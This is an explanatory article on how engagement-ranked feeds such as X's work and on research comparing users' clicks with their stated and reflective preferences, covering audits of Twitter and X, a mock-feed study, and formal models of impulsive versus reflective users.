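# Finding out what users of recommender systems want on reflection

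## How feeds are ranked and what it means to want something on reflection

A recommender system is software that selects which posts, videos or products a person sees, out of far more than anyone could look through. Examples include the home feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) and the suggested films on Netflix. Most recommender systems predict what a person will do with each item, such as click it, watch it or reply to it, and put the items with the most promising predictions at the top. People often say afterwards that what they were shown is not what they wanted. Researchers and some platforms have therefore tried asking people what they want, through surveys, buttons, written instructions and interviews.

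### One post's path through a feed

X makes a good example because the company has published much of its code. According to the description that X (2026) released with the code, candidate posts come from two sources when a user opens the app. Some are recent posts by accounts the user follows. The rest come from a retrieval model, which turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post on the platform, and fetches the posts whose lists best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the resulting pool at about 1,700 posts per request in the 2025 version of the code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

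The clip is still a candidate, so the system next predicts how the user will engage with it. Engagement means anything a user does with an item that the system can record, such as a click, a like, a reply or time spent watching. A neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, takes the user's past engagement as input and estimates a separate probability for each of fifteen actions. Most are welcome, such as replying or following the author, but four are unwelcome, namely tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

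The ranking formula turns these probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability), or S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the estimated probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is a number the company has chosen for how much that action should count. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) sharply distinguish the probabilities, which are a forecast, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment. More data can improve the forecast, but it can't determine how much a reply should count until someone has decided what the feed is for.

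In August 2026 X published its current weights, several of which appear in Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. With some invented probabilities for the divorce clip, the sum looks like this:

| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
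| Score | | | 0.043 |

A one-in-two-thousand chance of a report cancels nearly three quarters of what the other actions add to the score. Because the formula is a weighted sum, actions can substitute for one another at a fixed rate. One expected reply counts as much as ten expected likes. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, which Li and Gao give as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, it counted as much as twenty-seven. Changing a weight could therefore move a clip to a different place on the screen even if its forecasts stayed the same.

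The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and rescales the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It keeps the highest-scoring posts, checks them again for spam and violence, and mixes in advertisements. The user sees the clip, watches it twice, and neither likes it nor replies.

What a user views becomes data for ranking later posts. Social Media Today reported that X's model bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, so a few evenings of reading gossip can quickly change a feed. People disagree about how much a passive action, such as lingering on a post, should count. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula appeared to leave lingering out because, he argued, rewarding it promotes trashy material that people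 can't help looking at but would never repost. The list of predictions that X published in 2026 includes lingering.

Other large feeds have the same basic structure. Meta says Facebook's feed gathers the available posts, runs them through more than 100 prediction models, and combines the results into a "relevance score". One of those models, trained on surveys, predicts whether the person would call the post "worth your time", so survey answers already have a modest influence on ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, says that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and exceptions.

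Outsiders cannot rerun any of these systems in full. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places in X's 2025 release where the live code depends on a model, list or setting that X had not published. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the 2026 release added the weights but still left out the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations.

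### Why platforms rank by engagement

The first reason is that data is plentiful. Someone who scrolls for ten minutes produces data on every post they pass, and nobody has to interrupt them with a question. The second reason is retention, meaning whether users keep coming back to a platform over days or months, which companies care about much more than any single click.

The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which some users got a roughly chronological feed, newest posts first, instead of the ranked one. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. Over three months in 2020, users moved to such a feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. At Twitter, a group kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The systems behind these figures have since changed a great deal, but a later experiment found an effect in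 the same direction. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023, and switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement.

Time spent and posts seen measure how much people use a platform rather than retention, on which there is less public evidence. Several platforms told the workshop that their long-running chronological groups had substantially lower retention, with effects that lasted for months or years, but Cunningham and colleagues give no figures. They also point out that the ranked feeds in these experiments used plenty besides engagement predictions, including measures of quality. So the experiments show that a ranked feed keeps people on a platform better than a nearly unranked one, but not that engagement is the best thing to rank by.

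YouTube's experience suggests that some engagement signals predict whether people will return better than others do. In 2012 the company stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Ideally a platform would use the weights that produce the most retention, but finding them takes many large, long experiments, and the workshop found no agreed method.

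### Different senses of wanting

Even perfect retention would leave open whether users are glad they return. Discussing this requires several words for wanting, which one example can illustrate. Tom watches gossip clips most evenings. For two years he has also meant to learn Spanish, but when a Spanish lesson appears in his feed, he scrolls past it.

Tom's *revealed preference* (what he seems to want, judging by what he does) is overwhelmingly for gossip. A feed that ranks by engagement has little information besides his behavior, so it predicts that he is unlikely to engage with the Spanish lessons and ranks them low. This gives him fewer chances to behave differently.

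His *stated preference* is what he says he wants when someone asks, and it depends on the question. He says yes when asked whether he enjoyed the last clip, but Spanish when asked what he would like more of. His *ideal preference* is the stated preference he gives when asked what he would ideally want in his feed, as opposed to what he feels drawn to now.

A *momentary want* is the pull Tom feels towards an item when it appears. It isn't necessarily a mistake, and he may or may not endorse it later. Some evenings he puts the phone down annoyed with himself, but after a rotten day at work he may think an hour of celebrity divorce stories was exactly right.

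A *higher-order goal* is an aim about one's own wants or habits, such as wanting to care less about gossip. A feed could help Tom with an ordinary goal, learning Spanish, by adding a lesson or two without removing any gossip. To help him care less about gossip, it would have to show him less of it, leaving out some clips he would certainly have watched.

Finally, Tom's *reflective preference* is what he would want after considering his goals and values. No log contains it. What he says is evidence of it, and sometimes poor evidence, because a stated preference can be just as hasty as a click. Tom may tap "yes" to get a survey off his screen. He may answer "Spanish" because it sounds better than "gossip". If he thought about it for half an hour, he might realise that he wanted Spanish for a job he has stopped wanting, and that the clips are what he and his sister talk about on the phone. In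 that case his clicks were closer to his reflective preference than his answer was. (What kind of reflection would settle such a matter, and how much of it, is a question philosophers have fought over for a long time, and other researchers have built formal models of users whose wants conflict.)

### Where the idea of asking came from

Early recommender systems relied mostly on ratings. People scored items, and the system used the scores to choose more. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) describes how behavioural data then became the main input. It was far more plentiful, since it came from what users were doing anyway, and in many applications people responded better to the recommendations it produced. The paper cites Xavier Amatriain's view, based on his experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that such data beats explicit ratings "almost always". Companies also came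 to evaluate systems by behaviour, comparing what users did with two versions of a system. When behaviour and stated preferences disagreed, companies usually ignored the stated preferences.

Ekstrand and Willemsen object that a disagreement between what users say they want and what they do can mean opposite things. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the system should follow behaviour and the recommendations will be good. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour will entrench it. Tom's viewing record looks the same in both cases. Ekstrand and Willemsen take an example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure is whether people watch films, which does not distinguish someone who gets value from the service from someone who is addicted to it. Behaviour can also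 reflect a lack of decent alternatives.

They want recommenders to help people become their "better selves", and they list uses where past behaviour looks like a bad guide, such as eating more healthily, using less energy, changing one's taste in music, and clearing a feed of articles one reads only to be angry at them. They cite an early attempt, an energy-saving recommender that orders measures from easy (switching off the lights) to hard (buying a new washing machine) and suggests ones that fit what a person can already manage.

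Ekstrand and Willemsen make a modest argument, accepting that behavioural data should play a large part and that users may not know what they want. They also have few experiments to support it. Their main evidence that explicit input improves ordinary recommendations is a news recommender called Buzzr, which did better when it drew on the feeds a user had subscribed to than on a broader pool. The two readings are also not the only possible ones, since Tom might, on reflection, want both gossip and Spanish in some proportion that neither his clicks nor his one-word answer would reveal. Still, the central point holds up. A record of behaviour doesn't show whether the person approves of it, and asking is an obvious way to find out.

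### What a method of asking has to do

First, the system has to get an answer from Tom. He might fill in a survey under a clip, press a button, type a sentence or do a long interview. These methods differ a lot in how much effort they take and how much thought they prompt.

Then the system has to generalise from that answer. Tom will comment on a handful of items at most, while the next request brings in well over a thousand candidates he has never seen, so the system has to estimate what he would say about each of them. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) similarly says that any realistic recommender must acquire some information about users (for instance by asking them), predict the rest, and choose items while still uncertain.

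Last, someone has to decide how much the answer counts against engagement. A muted word counts absolutely, since the filter removes the post before scoring. In other cases the simplest way is to add a term to the ranking formula:

S = Σ (weight × predicted probability) + v × a

where a is the predicted chance that Tom would call the item worth his time, and v is the weight on that prediction. Say a gossip clip earns 0.30 from predicted engagement and a Spanish lesson earns 0.05, while the predicted answers are 0.3 for the clip and 0.8 for the lesson. The lesson overtakes the clip only if v is greater than 0.5. With v at 0.2 the clip wins by 0.36 to 0.21, and the order on Tom's screen is the same as if nobody had asked him.

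## Where people's clicks and their stated wishes part

Adding people's stated wishes to a ranking formula changes a feed only if those wishes differ from what their clicks suggest. Researchers can check for a difference by asking people about the posts a feed has picked for them.

### Asking about every post

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied Twitter's ranked timeline in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked timelines while hiding the posts from them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed.

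Participants then went through all the posts in random order. For each one, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was and how the post made them feel. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned and whether it attacked the other side. They then said whether they wanted to see posts like it when they used Twitter, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no". People could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total.

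The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because people deliberately chose which accounts to follow. If ranking by engagement gave people what they say they want, they should clearly prefer its posts to the newest posts from those accounts.

Milli and colleagues found that people said they wanted the posts in their ranked timeline only slightly more than those in their chronological one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread between participants' average answers about their chronological posts. In the study's 2023 preprint, which has the same title, people wanted 65% of the ranked posts and 63% of the chronological ones, and rejected 13% of each. For political posts, people preferred the chronological timeline by 0.18 SD, and they rejected 22% of the ranked posts, compared with 16% of the chronological ones.

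These differences are small, and people still wanted more than half of the political posts that the ranking picked. Anger is a plausible reason they didn't want the rest. Participants saw anger in 62% of the ranked political posts and 52% of the chronological ones. Hostility towards the other side appeared in 44% and 37% respectively. The ranked timeline also made readers feel somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD). Ranked posts made readers feel more of all four emotions measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less anger, reasoning that platforms keep whatever brings users back.

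Milli and colleagues compared people's stated wishes with the output of a system built to predict their clicks. They did not record what participants clicked. For evidence about behaviour, they relied on Twitter's internal experiments, in which the ranked timeline increased the time people spent on the platform.

The період was also unusual. Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines, far more than any other account's, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added code to boost him, which he denied. If Platformer was right, people saw some posts for reasons that had little to do with engagement. The sample also leaned Democratic and young, with 53% of participants aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Finally, people tend to follow accounts that the ranked timeline has shown them,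 so engagement ranking had already influenced the chronological timeline, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues had an answer for every post, so they could also build a timeline from those answers. They scored each post 1 for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. The table uses figures from the preprint to compare three timelines with the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

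| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preferences | Stated preferences, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Reader's anger | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader wants such posts | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ranking by stated preferences removed most of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added. But by most of these measures, the new timeline was still slightly angrier and more partisan than a chronological timeline of posts from followed accounts. The result in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the posts and to score them.

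The two timelines overlapped a little, so a typical participant rated about eighteen different posts and said "yes" to about eleven of them. The new timeline had room for ten, so it was close to a list of everything the person had approved of, and it hardly separated posts they would have loved from posts they merely didn't mind. A platform choosing from a thousand candidates would need much finer answers than these.

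Hostility also fell unevenly. Participants disliked attacks on their own side but tolerated attacks on the other. In the stated-preference timeline, 33% of political posts attacked the reader's opponents, almost the same as the 34% in Twitter's ranking. Posts from the opposing side became rarer. Milli and colleagues warn that a feed ranked this way could show people more opinions they already agree with, although they found no significant difference between the two rankings in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

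They contrast this with a study of Facebook by the economist Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preferences made people's feeds less dominated by their own racial or religious group. One explanation they offer is that favouring your own race or religion is largely a reflex, which people correct when they stop to think, whereas many would defend favouring their own party. If so, asking people what they want would reduce only the biases they don't endorse.

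The last column of the table shows the results of a simple fix, in which the researchers took half a point off every post that attacked the other side. That is too little to push a wanted post below one that left the reader indifferent, so the penalty works as a tie-breaker. It halved the share of political posts attacking the reader's opponents, to 17%, and people still got just as much of what they had asked for. But the researchers chose this penalty themselves, and nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted less hostility towards their opponents.

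These results all come from a pool of about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected. People might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had included more of them.

### The values people hold and the values a feed promotes

Someone can say "yes" to each post and still end up with a feed that has little to do with what matters to them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, therefore asked 715 American users of X about their values instead of about posts. The study took place in September and October 2024 and used quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

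Their vocabulary comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose refined theory of basic human values has 19 of them. They fall into four clusters:

- *self-transcendence*, which includes caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature
- *conservation*, which means conserving social order and covers following rules, tradition and a secure society
- *openness to change*, such as thinking for oneself and seeking novelty
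- *self-enhancement*, such as achievement and power

Schwartz holds that the values are related, so that some support one another and others conflict.

To use this on a feed, someone has to label each post with the values it expresses, and there are too many posts to label by hand. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes how GPT-4o, a language model, can be given a post and a few worked examples and rate how strongly the post expresses each of the 19 values, using whole numbers. But people disagree about the right answers. One reader may see tradition in a wedding photo, and another may see caring. For *Whose Values?* (2025), researchers collected 32,370 judgments from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts and trained a model to predict how a particular person would label a post. People agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with one another. Epstein and colleagues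 used this method.

The browser extension collected both of X's feeds, the ranked one and the one limited to followed accounts. For posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated how much each value changed a post's chance of being promoted into the ranked feed. Conservation values raised that chance most, and openness to change raised it a little. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement lowered it.

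They then compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

In the formula, n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 19 values and no ties, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/1140.

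People's own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with the values the algorithm amplified. If the two rankings were unrelated, a value would typically sit 7.7 places on the list (root mean square) from where the person had put it. The correlations correspond to 6.5 places for followed accounts and 8.3 for the algorithm's amplification. So people follow accounts that match their values moderately well, and what the algorithm then promotes matches them slightly worse than a random order would.

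Epstein and colleagues appear to take the amplification figures in the second comparison from a single regression across all participants. If so, the −0.150 figure shows how people's values compare with the algorithm's general tendency, not with what it did to their own feeds.

The correlation between participants' own values and the values the algorithm amplified differed greatly by party. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, and in a replication it was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly above zero for Republicans. Participants noticed only part of this mismatch. In both parties, the values they believed the algorithm amplified correlated weakly but positively with their own, so the feed suited them less well than they thought.

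Why would a system that learns from people's behaviour promote values they don't hold? Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected, and found that it depended on the kind of engagement. These are the correlations between people's own values and the values in the posts they engaged with:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
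| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, and reposts fit most closely. Replies had almost no relation to people's values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that many replies are arguments with posts people object to.

Replies made up only 6.8% of these engagements, but they weigh heavily in X's formula. Suppose that out of 100 actions, a person writes seven replies to argue with posts and likes 93 others. In 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 likes, so the replies would add 189 units to the score and the likes would add 93. At the 2026 rate of ten likes to a reply, the replies would still add 70.

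Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop based on this. A Democrat replies angrily to a post, the algorithm counts the reply as interest and finds similar posts, and those provoke more replies. Republicans would be less susceptible to this loop because more of what they see and reply to already fits their values.

No one has tested this loop causally, as the paper acknowledges. The labelled engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the bottom row of the table rests on about 65 of them. A simpler account would also fit the data. Posts popular across the whole platform expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so an algorithm that promoted whatever was popular would suit Democrats less well even if they never replied to anything. Telling these accounts apart would take an experiment, such as no longer counting replies for a random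 half of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

### A minute of scrolling against ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried to compare people's quick reactions with their considered ones on the same kind of material, which neither audit does. The participants, Americans aged 18 to 24, had one timed minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react by instinct. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages, highly partisan pages and outlets with low reliability ratings. Participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much they would like similar posts in their ideal feed.

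Participants gave their coins mainly to the better sources, but their taps and likes went to poor sources about as much as to good ones.

The design makes such a gap easy to produce. One task told people to act on instinct and the other asked about an ideal, so the instructions alone were likely to produce some difference. The posts also differed between the tasks, and people might choose a funny post from a bad source over a dull one from a good source for reasons unrelated to quality. Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. But ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so even a person with no strong views could easily meet that definition. Of the 38 people who passed the checks and used social media for news, 34 met it. The researchers left out the other four and interviewed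 some of the rest, so the final sample of 20 can show how people with a gap think about it but not how common the gap is.

Most participants blamed the feed. They said that algorithms promote controversy because it attracts engagement, that platforms earn money from this, and that a few very active and opinionated users make other users harder to hear. One participant, who had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more, pointed out that liking a post isn't always a request for more. People who felt in control of their feeds were the most satisfied with them.

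This is a reasonable account of real feeds, but it can't explain the mock feed result. The researchers chose those eight posts themselves, and participants still engaged with the poor ones.

In the interviews, each participant chose an imaginary person (a liberal activist, a curious independent or a young conservative) and built a feed for them. They ranked fifteen posts, threw out any they disliked and explained their reasons aloud. Kim and colleagues used an invented person so that participants would feel less pressure to look good. Participants mentioned accuracy and a balance of viewpoints most often, and entertainment least. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Another hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hatred between the parties. Participants also moved posts up when a label showed that the imaginary person's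 friend had liked them.

The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled it less than randomly ordered feeds did. They had more trustworthy sources near the top and about as much variety of political opinion.

That variety contrasts with the Twitter result, where selecting posts by people's answers filtered out the other side. The pool of posts here was different and much more balanced. But the participants were also choosing for an imaginary eighteen-year-old, and it is easier to prescribe opposing views to someone else than to read them yourself. What people think a good feed contains can differ from what they want in their own feed, even though both are stated preferences.

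Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves working for a platform that had to keep people scrolling. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. A system that learned from these two participants' choices would have missed their aim as badly as one that learned from their clicks.

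### What a gap proves

Both audits measured a system that X has since replaced with the one adapted from Grok. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, Musk gave November 2025 as the date of the switch to a purely AI-driven feed. The new system also ranks by predicted engagement, so similar gaps could well exist today, but the sizes measured in 2023 and 2024 are for the old system. Such changes affect the coin study less because it used a mock feed that no platform ranked.

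When a person's clicks and stated wishes disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is closer to what they want on reflection. The stated wish may be further from it, as with Tom's "Spanish". Kim and colleagues concede that a person's true preferences may be impossible to establish, and argue only that answers given with time to think approximate them better than hurried taps do. That is plausible, but their experiment assumes it without testing it.

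Sometimes neither measure is wrong. A woman who ranks caring for others first among her values might reply to a cruel post about refugees to tell its author off. By Epstein and colleagues' measure, her reply doesn't match her values, since the post expresses the opposite of caring. Yet she replied because of those values and might do it again tomorrow without regret. She may also not want to see ten more posts like it. Her behaviour is consistent with her stated values, and the mistake is to treat her reply as a request for similar posts. Tom's case is similar if he is happy with the gossip clip he is watching but would still rather see fewer of them next week, because a click concerns one post and an answer about "posts like this" concerns the future feed.

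The size of the gap between what people click on and what they say they want is a poor guide to how much weight a platform should give to what they say. Giving people the feed they asked for and finding out afterwards whether they are glad of it would provide better evidence. One experiment with recommendations tailored to people's ideals has tried to do this.

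## Models of users with conflicting preferences, and what behaviour alone can show

Behavioural data is much easier to collect than users' answers to questions, so platforms would benefit if they could infer users' reflective preferences from it. Theorists have used models of a user with two conflicting preferences to study whether this is possible.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling would be safer if the bowl held salad. Like a well-meaning host, the company running the platform in the paper's model wants only to make its users happy. But it sees only what they consume, so any harm it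 does comes from misreading them.

Each user has an impulsive self ("system 1"), which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self ("system 2"), which looks ahead. For Tom, a session of gossip clips would go like this:

1. Before he opens the app, his reflective self estimates whether the visit will be worth it overall, including the time he will waste. If not, he stays away.
2. Each item he watches is worth v on average to his reflective self, as long as it still wants more. Each item also costs him W, the value of what he would otherwise have done with the time.
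3. After each item, his reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability 1 − q it has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing to it.
4. With probability p, the item also appeals to his impulsive self, and he goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise his reflective self decides, and he leaves if he has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, q its "span" and v its value.

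A session therefore has two phases. Until Tom has had enough, he watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that he watches another p/(1 − p) items on average, because his impulsive self keeps going, and he loses W on each. Adding the phases gives the expected session length, E[T], and the expected utility, E[S], which is how much good the session does him by his reflective self's standards:

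E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second line comes out negative, he doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1 and Tom gets as much from a gossip clip as from a Spanish lesson, with v equal to 3 for both. He also wants four items of either kind on average, so q is 0.75. The only difference is that the clips are much harder to stop watching.

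| Content | p | Items wanted | Items watched, E[T] | Utility, E[S] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish lessons | 0.2 | 4 | 4.25 | 7.75 |
| Gossip clips | 0.875 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Slightly more gripping clips | 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The gossip session is more than twice as long as the lessons but does Tom about an eighth as much good. A platform that judged content by session length would choose the gossip. With the clips in the bottom row, a visit would last thirteen items and leave him worse off than staying away, so he quits. If a platform made its clips steadily more gripping, sessions would get longer until users suddenly left. In this example, sessions are longest when p is 8/9, where a visit does Tom no good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing that varies.

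Some pull can be good for the user, though. Suppose the more gripping clips are also better, so that v equals 3 + p. Then Tom's utility is 8 when p is 0 and peaks at 9 when p is 0.5. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.92, where his utility has fallen to zero.

A longer menu of suggestions is more likely to tempt the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of hooking it, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options, so there is a best length. Choosing the length to maximise engagement tends to make the menu too long, although Kleinberg and colleagues found cases where it makes the menu too short.

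### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that produces the longest sessions is not the best for the user, then it is either more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and less value per item.

The second problem can arise without any impulsive self. Suppose Tom wants to understand the Spanish subjunctive. He could watch two good videos worth 5 each or five padded ones worth 2 each. With W at 1, the good pair gives him a utility of 8 and the padded series 5, but the padded series keeps him on the platform longer.

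Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Sessions then differ in length mainly because some content satisfies a longer-lasting interest. A large video platform probably doesn't meet either condition across its whole catalogue, but it might meet both within a narrower category, such as recorded lectures.

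To find out what kind of content it has, a platform could insert a break into the feed. People who still want more will carry on, while people who were only hooked will often leave. The platform could also turn on autoplay and check whether gossip sessions lengthen more than science ones. Or it could survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the tests with breaks and autoplay depend on the designer's assumptions about how those features affect people.

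They don't estimate p, q or v for any real platform. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. In the model, everything Tom watches after he has had enough is worthless, even if it gives him something to talk about with his sister.

### Inferring value from when people return

It is hard to tell from a single session whether a user acted on impulse or on reflection, but what the user does afterwards may reveal more. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose that a gripping session makes people return soon but that this effect fades quickly, while a useful session makes them more likely to return long afterwards.

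Their method takes as input the time of each visit, the items in each session, and a list of numbers describing each item. It estimates two lists of numbers for every user, one for what pulls them in and one for what benefits them. Comparing these with the items in a session gives two strengths, a₁ for the pull and a₂ for the benefit. The rate at which the user visits is then:

rate = μ + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

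The sum runs over all past visits, s is the time since each one, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. The numbers b₁ and b₂ set how fast the two effects fade, with b₁ larger. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while.

Agarwal and colleagues mostly set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1 in their simulations. If a session's pull and benefit are equally strong, the pull contributes four times as much as the benefit immediately afterwards, a fifth as much after one unit of time, and a hundredth as much after two. Someone who returns after a longer gap is therefore more likely to be returning because of the benefit. Once the system has estimated both lists, it ranks items by benefit alone.

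Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough visits, this method recovers both lists correctly. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different speeds, that sessions vary enough to reveal the user's tastes, and that what the feed shows doesn't depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. The last condition doesn't hold for real feeds, because they use recent activity to choose what to show next.

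Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated benefit achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by pull and benefit together achieved almost half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. The method couldn't separate the two effects when they faded at the same speed. It also needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, but the estimates would then describe a group rather than an individual.

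A bigger worry is that returning may not be good evidence of benefit. Agarwal and colleagues concede that people may keep coming back to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model. They point to studies in which benefit and retention go together, and expect the method to be roughly right across many users. The method could also underestimate benefit. If Tom learned enough Spanish for his purposes and stopped coming back, it would count the lessons as having done little for him.

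Companies already use simpler versions of this idea. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest, describes rewards based on near-term behaviour that predicts whether users will stay. A recommendation gets credit for the saves and long clicks that follow it later in the session, and the system accounts for patterns that predict poor long-term outcomes. These rewards give an earlier signal of retention, but they aren't designed to distinguish people who return gladly from people who return out of habit.

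### Tying value down with one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. They estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did. A platform could rank items by that estimate instead of choosing a weight for each action by hand.

The method requires the researchers to assume what one action means, and they call this action an anchor. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on items they value.

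A simplified calculation shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviour. Suppose people value half of all items and press the button on 0.5% of them. Since they never press it on items they value, they must press it on 1% of the rest. Now suppose they press it on only 0.1% of the items they reply to. If the 1% rate also holds for unvalued items that get replies, a tenth of the items people reply to are unvalued, so there is a 90% chance that a user values an item they reply to.

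The 1% rate may not hold everywhere, however. People often click on something to see what it is before deciding that they want less of it. They therefore press the button more often on the bad items they clicked than on the bad items they ignored, which makes clicking look like a sign of dislike. To correct for this, Milli, Belli and Hardt drew a network of which actions affect which others, with links from clicking and opening to the button. They fitted it to three days of data on Twitter's algorithmic notifications, covering millions of users. These are some of the estimated probabilities that a user valued an item, given a single action:

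| Action | Without those links | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingered over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The starting probability was 0.5, so without the links most of these actions counted as evidence against value. The full network also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen (0.906), but not if they had clicked it while already in the app (0.641).

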